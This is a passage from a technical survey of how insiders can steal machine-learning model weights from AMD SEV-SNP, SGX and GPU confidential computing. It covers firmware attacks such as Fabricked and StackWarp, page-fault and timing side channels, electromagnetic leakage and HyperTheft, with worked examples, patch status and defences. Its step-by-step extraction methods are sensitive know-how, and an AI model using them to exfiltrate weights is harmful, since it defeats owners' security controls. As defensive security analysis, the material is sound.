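Schlüter and colleagues did not extract a model, but an insider could use their results to do so in two ways. The insider can run their own image and use a forged report to get the key broker to send it the key that decrypts the weights. Or they can run the owner's genuine image, let it pass every check, and use debug mode to read its memory after the key arrives.

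The host already stores the encrypted weights file, so the insider needs to steal only the 32-byte AES-256 key rather than copy 140 GB of weights out of the CVM. Limiting how much data can leave the CVM would therefore not stop this theft. If the CVM had already erased the key, the insider could still read the weights from its memory or use the GPU session keys stored there.

The insider can also write to the CVM's memory, and so change the weights or the code that runs them. A runtime monitor inside the CVM would offer little protection, because the insider could rewrite it too. Requesting another attestation report later would not be enough to protect the owner either, because an insider who had saved the guest policy's original ciphertext could presumably restore it before each report.

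Fabricked requires the insider to install modified UEFI firmware. Many server motherboards accept only firmware signed by their vendor, and some enforce this with a separate chip, so an ordinary administrator at a cloud company that uses them might not be able to carry out the attack alone. But SEV-SNP does not rely on this protection, and cloud companies often design their own motherboards. The owner of the weights would therefore have to trust the people who sign the firmware, which is the kind of trust SEV-SNP should make unnecessary.

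The researchers tested one processor, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135, because they had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4. They also chose not to test on rented cloud servers, because bad firmware could have disabled the machines. AMD later released fixes for all three generations, so the flaw probably affects other processors too.

### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

Later attacks by members of the ETH Zurich group reached the same results by other means. BreakFAST requires control of only the hypervisor, so it doesn't need modified firmware. It is a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without the necessary rights gets a more privileged party to act for them. The hypervisor creates a CVM and makes the address of an internal control component overlap with the CVM's memory. It then requests a routine PSP operation on that memory. The PSP's write goes to the control component instead, which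 accepts it because the PSP has the highest privilege on the chip.

This gives the attacker control over the network that configures the whole chip. The attacker can switch off the IOMMU's protection of CVMs and use a device to read and write their memory. Giersfeld and colleagues report that their attacks took 1 to 25 milliseconds. According to XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), forging attestation and enabling debug mode succeeded every time on a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 processor.

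XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack that also needs control of only the hypervisor but does not redirect writes. Processor cores keep recent data in caches, and other parts of the chip normally check those caches before using main memory. Staleus turns off this check for the PSP. The PSP then reads outdated values from memory, and the cores can later overwrite what it has written. The attacker uses these effects to forge the guest context page.

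Mior also attacks the set-up of the RMP, but sends the PSP's requests to a device the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team used a graphics card because they believe the PSP reads values back to check that they arrived. The card returned the expected values. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports that the attack passes the PSP's initialization checks while leaving critical memory protections uninitialized.

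The debug-mode attack in Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, on the same EPYC 9135 model that the group used for Fabricked. It also worked with ciphertext hiding enabled, the AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory, because the PSP itself decrypted the data for the attacker. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the UEFI firmware, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card, which is easy to find on a server built to run large models.

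Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published another software attack, Skyfall, in the same week as the Mior coverage. *SKYFALL* traces the leak to data left behind in the processor's cache, and the attack does not involve the interconnect. The researchers used the attack to recover a disk-encryption key from a test CVM, whose kernel they had altered to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could instead step through the CVM's instructions until the key appeared there.

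### Which attacks AMD has fixed

AMD can repair these interconnect attacks with firmware. The table gives the position as of December 2026.

| Attack | What the insider must control | Tested processors | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510) | Hypervisor and UEFI | EPYC 9135 | Released for Zen 3 to Zen 5 servers in November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST (CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972) | Hypervisor | EPYC 9334 and 9135 | Platform firmware, announced in May 2026 |
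| Staleus (CVE-2025-54509) | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 and 9135 | AMD has issued an advisory |
| Mior | Hypervisor, UEFI and a PCIe device | EPYC 9135 | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December 2026 |

For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum firmware version that a repaired server's attestation report must show. The minimum is 0x1D on the EPYC 7003 series, 0x1C on the 8004 and 9004 series, and 0x5 on the 9005 series. The 7003 series must also report a particular mitigation bit. A key broker should enforce these minimums, as it should for EntrySign. The published forgery changes only the software measurement, so an unrepaired server cannot use it to pass as a repaired one.

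Requiring the Fabricked fix does not protect against Mior. The Mior team says its attack exploits a separate flaw and worked before and after that fix. When The Hacker News reported on Mior on 13 November 2026, AMD had listed the SEV firmware but was still planning to give server makers the platform firmware in December. As with EntrySign, the owner of the weights depends on the server maker and the host's operator for the BIOS update. AMD (2026) directs customers to their server maker for BreakFAST too.

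The process of fixing such flaws also gives insiders an advantage. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and AMD's fixes were available months before the flaw was made public in April 2026. Such a delay is standard because operators need time to install updates. But the researchers point out that in confidential computing the cloud provider may be the attacker, and it has to learn of the flaw before its customers do.

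### Why there is no matching result for Intel

The Fabricked team also considered Intel's processors but soon found that it could not analyse them. Intel checks the firmware's configuration with signed code modules and a program similar to microcode, both of which run on the ordinary cores rather than on a separate security processor. The mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, and the team had no information about Intel's memory routing to design experiments from.

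The researchers relied on AMD's documentation, open-source reference firmware and published PSP code. More routing attacks have been published against AMD than against Intel partly because outsiders can inspect more of AMD's design, so the difference does not show that Intel's routing is safer.

Some evidence favours Intel. Schlüter and colleagues cite a review in which Google Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, examined the threat of malicious firmware to TDX and found no weakness. The team also said that missing specifications and source code were a problem for its evaluation. XCA says Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no equivalent of the PSP as its root of trust, but leaves open whether something like BreakFAST would work there.

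### StackWarp

StackWarp exploits simultaneous multithreading (SMT), often called hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once. On a cloud server, a CVM may run on one of a core's hardware threads while the hypervisor controls the other. The attack leaves the RMP and the memory encryption intact.

The attack targets the CVM's stack, an area of memory where a program keeps temporary data and records where to continue after each function. A register called the stack pointer holds the current position in the stack, and almost every function call changes it. AMD's processors have a circuit called the stack engine that speeds up these changes. According to The Hacker News (2026), the hypervisor can interfere with the stack engine through a previously undocumented control bit. By using the bit from the sibling thread at the right moment, the hypervisor can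 shift the stack pointer inside the CVM.

In a toy example, a program calls a function to check a password. Position 7 on the stack contains the note "continue at line 41", where the program rejects a wrong password. Position 8 contains an older note, "continue at line 90", where the program opens a session. If the attacker moves the stack pointer from 7 to 8 just before the function ends, the program continues at line 90 and skips the rejection. The attacker does not need to read or decrypt anything, because the CVM reads its own valid data from the wrong place.

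In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) used such shifts to bypass the password check of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, and the password prompt of sudo, which gives a user administrator rights. They also used them to run their own code in the CVM's kernel. An attacker with code in the kernel can read the weights like any other data in the CVM, because the processor decrypts them as usual. An owner could block the OpenSSH attack by leaving remote login out of the image, but could not leave out the kernel.

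The team also recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature. RSA's security depends on keeping two prime numbers secret while publishing their product. To save time, signing programs often compute a signature separately for each prime and combine the results. An error in one half can reveal the primes, as a tiny example shows:

- The secret primes are 5 and 11, the public product is 55, and the public exponent is 3. For the message 2, the correct half-results are 3 and 7, which combine to give the signature 18.
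- A fault changes the second half-result from 7 to 8, and the combined signature becomes 8.
- Anyone can now calculate 8³ − 2 = 510. The largest number that divides both 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. The other is 55 ÷ 5 = 11.

The correct signature, 18, gives 18³ − 2 = 5,830, which is a multiple of 55 and so reveals nothing. Someone with a real CVM's private key could impersonate that CVM to any system that trusts its signatures.

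StackWarp builds on CacheWarp, a 2023 attack from CISPA. In CacheWarp, the hypervisor used a processor instruction that empties the cache without first saving its contents to memory. A value the CVM had just written could disappear, and the CVM would continue with the old one. This defeated AMD's integrity goal for SEV-SNP. Both attacks let attackers take over a program's control flow and gain administrator rights inside a CVM, but StackWarp does so by changing where the program reads data, without altering the stored values.

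### The cost of turning off hyperthreading

StackWarp affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, according to CISPA. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025 and scheduled an April 2026 firmware release for some embedded processors. Ruiyi Zhang, one of the researchers, advises operators to install the updates and consider temporarily disabling hyperthreading for CVMs that need especially strong integrity.

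Disabling hyperthreading halves the number of hardware threads, so a 16-core processor such as the EPYC 9135 offers 16 instead of 32. This matters to a cloud company that sells capacity by the thread. Speed usually falls by less than half, because two threads on one core share the same circuits, but the loss depends on the software. A model that runs mainly on GPUs would probably slow down less than one that runs on the CPU, unless it often moves data between the GPUs and the CPU.

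The owner of the weights can check this setting without relying on the operator's word. The attestation report includes the guest policy, and Giersfeld and colleagues list multithreading among that policy's options. A key broker could refuse to release the key to any CVM whose policy allows multithreading. This check is only useful on a server with the interconnect fixes, because an attacker who can rewrite the guest context page can also change the policy.

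### Low severity scores for complete breaks

The official severity ratings for both attacks are surprisingly low. AMD gave StackWarp 4.6 out of 10, or medium, under version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). TechRadar's *AMD CPU users beware* reports a score of 3.2, or low, presumably from an earlier version. The abstract of *StackWarp* (2026), however, describes the flaw as "fully breaking integrity".

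Fabricked is also rated medium, with a score of 5.9 under version 4, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54510* (2026). The accompanying description says the flaw could compromise the guest's integrity but does not mention confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues demonstrated that an attacker could both read and write all of the CVM's memory.

Part of the difference arises because CVSS lowers the score if an attack requires administrator privileges. That is reasonable for an ordinary server, where an administrator can already read everything, but the main purpose of SEV-SNP is to keep the administrator out. An owner who fears a host-software insider should therefore give the researchers' assessment more weight than the score, and should not postpone a required firmware version because AMD rated the flaw medium.

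## Weights inferred from page faults, timing and electromagnetic emissions

Fabricked and StackWarp exploit flaws that AMD can repair. Even when the isolation works as designed, a host can learn about a model by watching which memory pages the protected program accesses and how long each step takes, both of which can depend on the weights.

### Page faults and single-stepping

A host can mark a page of a protected program's memory as absent. When the program next tries to access that page, the processor stops it and reports a page fault. The host records which page it was, restores it and lets the program continue, without seeing the page's contents. Researchers call this a controlled channel, and it has none of the noise that affects most timing attacks.

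Suppose a program calls one function when a secret number is positive and another when it is negative. If the functions are on different pages, a single page fault reveals the sign. Page faults give only coarse information, however, because a page is 4 KiB. They can't distinguish two functions on the same page, and a loop that stays within pages already in use causes no more faults.

Single-stepping gives the host finer detail than page faults alone. With an open-source tool called SGX-Step, the host sets a timer to interrupt an SGX enclave after each instruction, then checks which pages that instruction used. This gives the host a list of pages with the exact number of instructions executed on each, so it can distinguish two paths through a function on the same page if one is a single instruction longer. Researchers have shown similar single-stepping on SEV and TDX.

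### From instruction counts to weights

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025), Spielman, Oswald and colleagues used these instruction counts to recover a neural network's weights. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It passes the sum to an activation function, which makes the output non-linear.

Several common activation functions compute an exponential. In SGX's mathematics library, the code for the exponential has 11 exits, and the value of the sum determines which one it takes. If the sum is above about 88.72, the result is too large for the number format, and the function returns after 17 instructions. If it is below about −103.97, the result is too close to zero, and the function returns after 18. Ordinary values need a longer calculation.

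The attacker knows these thresholds from the public source code. For example, a neuron with one input x, a secret weight w of 4 and a secret bias b of 8 computes the sum 4x + 8.

1. The attacker submits x = 100. The sum is 408, and the host counts 17 instructions, so the sum must be above 88.72. With x = 10, the sum is 48 and the count is longer. The threshold therefore lies somewhere between these two inputs.
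2. The attacker tries the midpoint, 55, which gives the short count again. So do 32.5 and 21.25, but 15.6 gives the longer one. Continuing to halve the range leads to x = 20.18, which means that 20.18w + b = 88.72.
3. The same search among negative inputs finds the other threshold at x = −27.99, so −27.99w + b = −103.97.
4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 48.17w = 192.69. The weight is therefore 4, and the bias is 8.

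Halving a range of 90 twenty times narrows it to less than 0.0001. The attacker needs two different thresholds because, if every equation had 88.72 on the right, a weight of zero and a bias of 88.72 would satisfy them all.

The attacker first calibrates by repeatedly multiplying each input by ten until the sum passes one of the thresholds. The threshold it passes reveals the sign of that input's weight. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, so the attacker then needs 12 equations. To get each equation, the attacker varies one input and holds the others at small random values.

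### Results on an SGX enclave

The main test used a network that predicts insurance costs, running inside an SGX enclave on a version of TensorFlow for small devices. Its first layer has 100 neurons with 11 inputs each, which makes 1,200 weights and biases. After calibration, the attack recovered them with an average error of less than 1%, using 20 queries per parameter, or 24,000 for the whole layer. A log in the paper shows 1,439 runs in 953 seconds, and at that pace the attack would take a little over four hours. Spielman and colleagues compare this with earlier attacks that use only a model's answers, which need around 100 queries per parameter and access to the model's output probabilities.

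The average conceals some large errors.

| Search steps per equation | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.84 | 786 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |
| 55 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |

At 20 steps, at least one parameter was still badly wrong, so a careful attacker would search further, but going beyond 30 steps made almost no difference. The team suspects rounding problems in neurons with very small weights or a mix of very small and very large ones. Adding three equations per neuron reduced the largest error by 28% in a test at 25 steps.

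An insider who controls the host software has all the access the attack needs if they can also submit queries, for example as an ordinary customer. The attack also assumes that the insider knows the enclave's code and the network's architecture, and that the network accepts inputs of any size.

### Why deeper layers resist

The attacker can choose the first layer's inputs, but the second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs. Once the first layer's weights are known, the attacker can calculate backwards to find an input that produces a desired output. Often no such input exists. The sigmoid function, for example, only produces values between 0 and 1, so four sigmoid neurons feeding the next layer through weights smaller than 1 can never contribute more than 4 in total, far below 88.72.

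The exponential code also has six thresholds between about −1.04 and 1.04, which are easier to reach. Spielman and colleagues tried these on a small network with two sigmoid layers. For one neuron in the second layer, they found 35 usable sets of inputs, although five equations would have been enough. But the code treats positive and negative sums alike near zero, so they could not determine the sums' signs or solve for the weights.

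Networks with many neurons per layer can produce larger sums, so they may be more exposed. The team suggests, but did not test, combining the attack with older methods by holding the stolen first layer constant in a copy of the network and training the other layers on the original's outputs.

The method is a poor fit for a large language model. Its users choose tokens, and the model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker cannot submit arbitrary values and halve the range between them. A model on a confidential GPU also computes most of its activation functions on the GPU, which the host's page faults and timer interrupts do not reach. Spielman and colleagues left transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to future work. They expect the method to work on CVMs but tested it only on SGX.

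### Architectures from instruction timing

An attacker can also recover the network's architecture. *DNN Latency Sequencing*, by Park, Kong and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, also single-steps an SGX enclave, but measures how long each instruction takes. A single measurement reveals little, because most instructions take only a few cycles, but a long series forms a pattern that differs between types of layer because they call different functions.

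The attacker first identifies the sequence of functions. They then divide each function into basic blocks, which are short stretches of instructions without a branch, and estimate which blocks ran and in what order. They use these sequences to infer the number and types of layers, and settings such as filter sizes. Averaging several runs reduces the noise.

| Software library | Accuracy of the recovered architecture |
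|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% |

For Darknet, the function sequence alone revealed the layers and several key settings with 99.2% accuracy. The finer analysis recovered further settings with 90.9% average accuracy. The attacker must know which version of the library the enclave uses and have a copy of the program to study.

The attack recovers no weights. It poses little risk to a company that fine-tunes a public model, because the architecture is already public. It matters more to a developer with an unpublished design, and it could reveal the architecture that an attacker must already know to use the activation-function attack. Park and colleagues also note that it would make HyperTheft, which works from encrypted memory, more accurate.

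### Decision trees

A decision tree is a simpler model, common in credit scoring and medicine. At each node it compares one feature of the input, such as a person's age, with a threshold, and then goes left or right. The threshold plays the same role as a weight in a neural network. Every node tests the original input, so the attacker can reach even the deepest nodes by choosing suitable inputs and avoids the problem posed by a neural network's deeper layers.

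Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026), in *TrEEStealer*, rebuild a decision tree by observing which branch it takes at each node. To find out which feature a node tests, they change one feature at a time until the node sends the input the other way. They then find the threshold by repeatedly halving that feature's range. In their example, the feature runs from 2 to 7. The tree goes left for 4.5 and 3.25 and right for 2.625 and 2.938, so the threshold must be between 2.938 and 3.25, and the attack records the midpoint, 3.094.

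Each query also narrows the range for every other node on the same path, so the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of leaves (the end points of the tree). In the closest earlier attack, it grows with the square of that number. The attacker needs only the model's final answer, not a confidence score.

The method of observing which branches a decision tree takes depends on the processor. On SEV, the hypervisor combines page faults, single-stepping and performance counters. On Intel's Xeon 6, the attack reads a register that records the last 194 branches taken, which the processor does not clear when it leaves an SGX enclave. Sander and colleagues found exploitable code in OpenCV, mlpack and emlearn, three widely used libraries. They report that the attack can recover the full tree, including repeated tests of the same feature, more faithfully than earlier attacks. The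 search's final step size limits the precision of the recovered thresholds.

### Electromagnetic emissions from GPUs

The attacks above observe the CPU. An insider with physical access can also measure a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Switching a bit in a register takes energy, so changing four bits produces slightly stronger emissions than changing two.

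An attacker who knows the inputs can test guesses for a weight against these emissions. Suppose a register starts at zero and receives the product of an input and a secret weight. If the weight is 3, the inputs 1 and 5 give 3 and 15, or 11 and 1111 in binary, which change two and four bits. If the weight is 7, the products are 7 and 35, or 111 and 100011, which both change three bits. Stronger emissions for the input 5 than for the input 1 would therefore favour 3 over 7. In practice the difference is tiny, and the attacker needs thousands of measurements to separate it from noise.

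In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from the electromagnetic emissions of Tensor Cores, the circuits in Nvidia GPUs that do most of the matrix arithmetic for large models. They placed a probe over the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. GPU threads run in groups of 32, and the team modelled the combined energy use of a group, whereas earlier work had modelled a single thread. The paper reports that the attack needed 100,000 to 300,000 measurements on average, compared with millions for the earlier attack. Combining several calculations that used the same weight reduced this to about 10,000 in one case.

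The researchers chose inputs that were mostly zero, so that each result depended on only one weight. An attacker cannot do this with a language model, for the same reason that it is hard to search one for activation thresholds. The attacker would instead have to measure individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, which the researchers did not attempt.

In a second experiment, Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna behind glass, 100 cm from an RTX 4090 graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation and tried to find the last one among 5,106 candidates. After two million measurements, the correct value ranked first for one matrix but only fifth and twelfth for two others. They call this a proof of concept and say exploiting it is not yet practical.

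They also argue that a thief may not need to steal the whole model. Many companies adapt an open model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition called an adapter. Someone who steals the adapter can combine it with the open model to get the company's model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a typical adapter might consist of two thin matrices with 65,536 weights in total, or 0.4% of the original number.

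The argument is sound, but the team has not stolen an adapter. Even the 65,536 adapter weights for a single matrix are more than 200 times as many as the team recovered from the Jetson. If a developer trained its model from scratch, the attacker would need every weight.

Horvath and colleagues did not test a confidential GPU. The H100 still computes with unencrypted weights in confidential mode, so that mode would probably not prevent this kind of leak. Placing a probe over a data-centre GPU would be harder than over the Jetson's exposed chip, because the attacker would have to remove the heatsink and still keep the GPU cool. Metal shielding would stop an attacker from picking up the emissions at a distance. The proposed defences against a probe on the chip are to mix random values into the calculation or shuffle its order.

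### Timing from a neighbouring GPU

Another attack on GPU servers needs neither physical access nor control of the host. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers two customers with separate GPUs in the same server. One customer repeatedly times reads from their own buffer in main memory. These reads slow slightly when the other customer's GPU writes to many different pages of main memory, because both GPUs use the same memory controller.

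The attack targeted language models that were too large for their GPU, or configured as if they were, so they kept moving data to and from main memory. The attacker could tell when a model was generating text and for how long, and used this to estimate the length of each answer. The estimates ranked the answers almost correctly by length (rank correlation about 0.99) when the attacker could tell the requests apart. For the three larger models, this worked in six of nine trials.

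For some models, the attacker could also infer when the model had refused a request, because refusals were shorter than answers. This failed for Mistral-7B, which answered nearly all the test prompts at full length. The attack does not recover the model's weights or any text.

Song and colleagues did not test confidential mode, but two of their results suggest that the current version would leak little. They found no usable signal from transfers through an intermediate buffer in main memory or from writes that kept reusing a small area. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode send their data through a staging buffer, which probably behaves similarly. Trusted I/O would remove that buffer, which could bring the leak back.

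The channel adds little for an insider who controls the host software, who can already watch the volume and timing of traffic to the GPU. A cloud company can protect its customers from each other by placing them on different memory controllers, which reduced the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3 nanoseconds in the researchers' test.

### Constant-time code

The general remedy for page-fault and single-stepping attacks is constant-time code, which executes the same instructions and accesses the same memory regardless of the secret values. Cryptographers have written their libraries this way for years, but machine-learning libraries are mostly written for speed, and some avoid these leaks only by accident.

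The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A compiler can translate it into a jump, which the program takes only for some values, or into a conditional move, which executes the same instructions every time. In the SGX test, the compiler's choice depended on its optimisation setting. Spielman and colleagues examined several libraries for memory accesses or branches that depend on the input.

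| Software | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, optimisation off | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, optimised for size | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | No leak found | Leaks | No leak found | No leak found |
| TensorFlow on a CPU | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found |
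| PyTorch | No leak found | Not applicable | Leaks | Depends on the processor |

An insider could easily undo this accidental protection, as the last entry shows. If the processor supports vector instructions, which process several numbers at once without branching, PyTorch's softmax uses them. Otherwise it uses a version that leaks. An SGX enclave usually has to rely on the host to report which instructions the processor supports, so an insider can falsify the report and force the program to use the leaking version.

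Constant-time code slows some models more than others. A neural network might lose little speed, because vector instructions are fast and mostly avoid branches, but the paper does not measure the slowdown. Some floating-point instructions also take longer for certain values, even in code without branches. Decision trees would slow down more, because the simplest constant-time version evaluates every node. A full tree with ten levels of decisions would need 1,023 comparisons for each input instead of ten.

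Hardware changes can help but do not replace careful programming. Intel's AEX-Notify, available on recent processors, lets an enclave disrupt single-stepping, so the host can no longer count instructions exactly. The enclave's developer has to turn it on, and it does not stop the host from observing page faults. Limits on the number of queries or the size of inputs would slow the activation-function attack, but Spielman and colleagues regard them as supplements to secure code.

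Intel makes developers responsible for preventing memory accesses that depend on secrets, and AMD gives programmers similar advice for SEV-SNP, so neither company is likely to treat these leaks as defects in its TEE. The model's owner is left responsible for preventing the leaks, but usually did not write the machine-learning library and would have to inspect the compiled program as well as its source code. Attestation lets the owner release the key only to the exact build that passed the inspection.

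## HyperTheft: rebuilding a model from encrypted memory

Constant-time code hides which instructions and addresses a program uses, but not whether a value in memory has changed. On AMD servers older than Zen 5, the hypervisor can read a CVM's encrypted memory. Because the encryption is deterministic, the hypervisor can tell when the CVM writes the same value to the same address twice in a row. HyperTheft, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in 2024, uses these repetitions to build a working substitute for the neural network inside the CVM.

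An insider who controls the host software on such a server has all the access the attack needs. The attacker must also know what type of input the network takes, such as chest X-rays, and whether it sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number. They don't need to know the network's structure or have any of its training data.

### The ciphertext side channel

SEV encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. Without breaking the encryption, the host can see when a write leaves a block's ciphertext unchanged, which researchers call a ciphertext collision. *CIPHERLEAKS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used this side channel to attack cryptographic software on SEV. AMD rated the vulnerability medium severity.

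Suppose a program sets a block to zero and then writes one bit of a secret key there. If the ciphertext changes, the bit is 1; otherwise, it is 0. The attacker can read the source code of a public cryptographic library to find out which write corresponds to which bit. A typical private key has only one or two thousand bits, and each is independent of the others.

The host can also build a dictionary of ciphertexts. AMD (2022) explains in its guidance for programmers that an attacker who knows when a program stores zero can record the ciphertext and later recognise a zero at the same address.

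### Why a neural network produces collisions

Matrix multiplication uses the same instructions and addresses whatever the weights are. The useful collisions come from intermediate results, which the program keeps writing to the same working memory. The weights cause no useful collisions because they are already in memory before the run begins.

These results are floating-point numbers, so two of them would rarely be equal by chance. Yuan and colleagues found that the results repeat mainly because of activation functions. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, and the sigmoid function's outputs for very large inputs are so close that rounding can make them identical.

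For example, a neuron receives the inputs 2 and 1 and writes its output to a block that contains only zeros. If its weights are 3 and −4, the sum is 2×3 − 1×4 = 2. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the program writes 2 and the ciphertext changes. If the weights are 1 and −4, the sum is −2. ReLU turns this into zero, so the program writes zero over zero and the ciphertext stays the same. The host can therefore tell whether the sum was positive without knowing the inputs or the weights.

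This is useful because a classifier divides its possible inputs into regions. In a simple network, each neuron separates inputs that give a positive sum from those that give a negative one. Thousands of collisions together therefore contain a lot of information about how the network separates classes.

### Equivalent weights instead of exact ones

Calculating the exact weights from these collisions would be much harder than recovering a key. Each collision depends on many weights and on inputs that the host cannot see, and some weights leave no trace. An attacker who does not know the network's structure also cannot tell which calculation caused which collision.

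Yuan and colleagues add that a few wrong weights can make a network useless. They cite attacks that ruined a network by changing one to five of its roughly 10 million weights. This is a weaker reason to give up on exact recovery than the missing information, because those attackers chose the most damaging changes. GPUHammer's flips in the fraction bits of a weight had almost no effect.

The team instead looks for any weights that perform the same task. To test whether very different weights can do the same job, it trained 40,000 small networks to decide if exactly one of two numbers is positive. Their accuracy ranged from about 50% to over 99.9%, and the weights of the accurate networks were scattered across many separate regions.

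HyperTheft produces a surrogate, a new model that mostly gives the same answers as the original but has different weights and often a different structure. This is a narrower theft than copying the weights file, but it may be enough for a competitor who wants only the model's function.

### The hypernetwork

A hypernetwork is a neural network that generates the weights of another network. HyperTheft's hypernetwork takes a record of collisions, called a trace, and generates weights for the surrogate.

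The trace covers one run of the victim's network. For each memory address, the attacker records a 1 when a write leaves the ciphertext unchanged and a 0 when it changes. If the ciphertexts at one address are A, A, B, B and C, the record is 1, 0, 1, 0. The attacker drops addresses that never have a collision, orders the rest by first write, and joins their records into one sequence that can contain millions of entries.

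An encoder compresses this sequence into 64 numbers, and a separate decoder for each layer of the surrogate expands them into that layer's weights. The compression forces the encoder to discard collisions unrelated to the network's task.

The attacker trains the hypernetwork in advance, without touching the victim's network:

1. The attacker collects data of the same type as the victim's but from other classes. For a network that tells cats from dogs, photographs of ships and trucks would do.
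2. They pair up the classes and train an ordinary network to separate each pair. Eight classes give 28 pairs.
3. They run one of these networks on an image and record its trace. The hypernetwork turns the trace into weights for a surrogate.
4. They test the surrogate on an example from the same pair and use its error to adjust the encoder and decoders. They never train the surrogate directly.
5. They repeat this with other pairs until the hypernetwork generates good weights for all of them.

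In early experiments, using all of a pair's examples in each training step rarely worked, because learning one task undid the progress on another. Using one randomly chosen example per step solved this. Training took 7.5 hours on a single consumer graphics card, in 30 rounds of 15 minutes. Because the hypernetwork trains on many tasks, it can generate weights for tasks outside its training data.

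To copy a network with more than two classes, the attacker builds one surrogate per class. During training, the class of the image that produced the trace always counts as "yes" and the other class as "no". A trace of the victim's network processing a dog therefore gives a surrogate that answers "dog or not". Copying a ten-class network takes at least ten runs, one per class. An insider who can submit queries could easily arrange these runs, but one who only watches would have to wait for every class to appear and work out which class each run belonged to.

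The attacker can improve the result by majority voting. Adding random noise to the 64 numbers before decoding them gives slightly different weights each time, so the attacker can build many surrogates from a single trace. The surrogates make different mistakes, and their most common answer is right more often than any single surrogate's.

### Accuracy of the stolen models

Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights for 17 victim networks. Most were image classifiers, including LeNet, an early and very small design; ResNet, a deeper one; and the vision transformer (ViT), which uses the same type of layers as a language model. The following results use one surrogate per yes-or-no decision, except where the table lists voting.

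| Task | Victim networks | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two classes | LeNet, ResNet, ViT | 94–98% | 84–97% |
| Chest X-rays, two classes | LeNet, ResNet | 90–95% | 83–89% |
| CIFAR10 photographs, two classes | LeNet, ResNet, ViT | 90–95% | 77–88% |
| ImageNet photographs, two classes | LeNet, ResNet, ViT | 90–95% | 77–87% |
| ImageNet photographs, ten classes | ResNet | 90–95% | 68–73% |
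| The same, with a deeper surrogate | ResNet | 90–95% | 76–83% |
| The same, with 21 shallow surrogates voting | ResNet | 90–95% | 91–94% |

The paper's headline range of 77% to 97% leaves out the weakest results, which came from a single shallow surrogate on ten classes. Voting more than made up for this weakness. In a separate test on share prices, the surrogate's prediction error was almost the same as the victim model's.

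Random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two classes and 10% with ten. A hypernetwork that ignored the trace would also score about 50% on the two-class tasks, because it would have no information about which of two unfamiliar classes to label "yes". The ImageNet results are especially good evidence that the trace contains useful information, since the team trained the hypernetwork only on CIFAR10 and removed the classes that the two datasets share.

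HyperTheft can also be compared with an attacker who has suitable images, asks the victim's network to label them, and trains a copy on the answers. To match HyperTheft's surrogates, this attacker needed at least 70% as many queries as the victim had training images. Matching the victim's accuracy took at least 80%, but only about 15% if the copy started from HyperTheft's weights. HyperTheft may therefore be most useful for reducing the number of queries needed to copy a model, although the attacker then needs images of the right classes.

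The leak occurs in more than one version of the software. On CIFAR10, the surrogates for LeNet and ResNet reached 75–83% accuracy with four versions of PyTorch and 77–81% with Glow, a compiler that turns a network into a standalone program. Knowing the victim model's structure made little difference on two-class tasks.

The team simulated most of the traces with Intel Pin, which records a program's memory writes on an ordinary machine, instead of collecting them from a real CVM. SEV-Step, a tool that can record memory writes instruction by instruction, required a Linux kernel too old for the current SEV-SNP firmware. On programs that both tools could run, their records were identical, and Yuan and colleagues report that HyperTheft still worked when the simulation omitted 63 of every 64 writes.

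For ViT, HyperTheft used a less precise tool, CipherLeak, and rebuilt only the attention layers, assuming the rest of the model was public. The simulation is probably realistic, but HyperTheft did not rebuild a whole network from a trace recorded on a running CVM.

### Membership inference and bit flips

A surrogate can also help with attacks that normally require access to the weights. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's X-ray, was in the training data. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The attack succeeded 57% to 66% of the time with HyperTheft's surrogates and 67% to 81% with the victim's real weights. The surrogate's rate for chest X-rays was about 60%, which is weak evidence about any individual patient.

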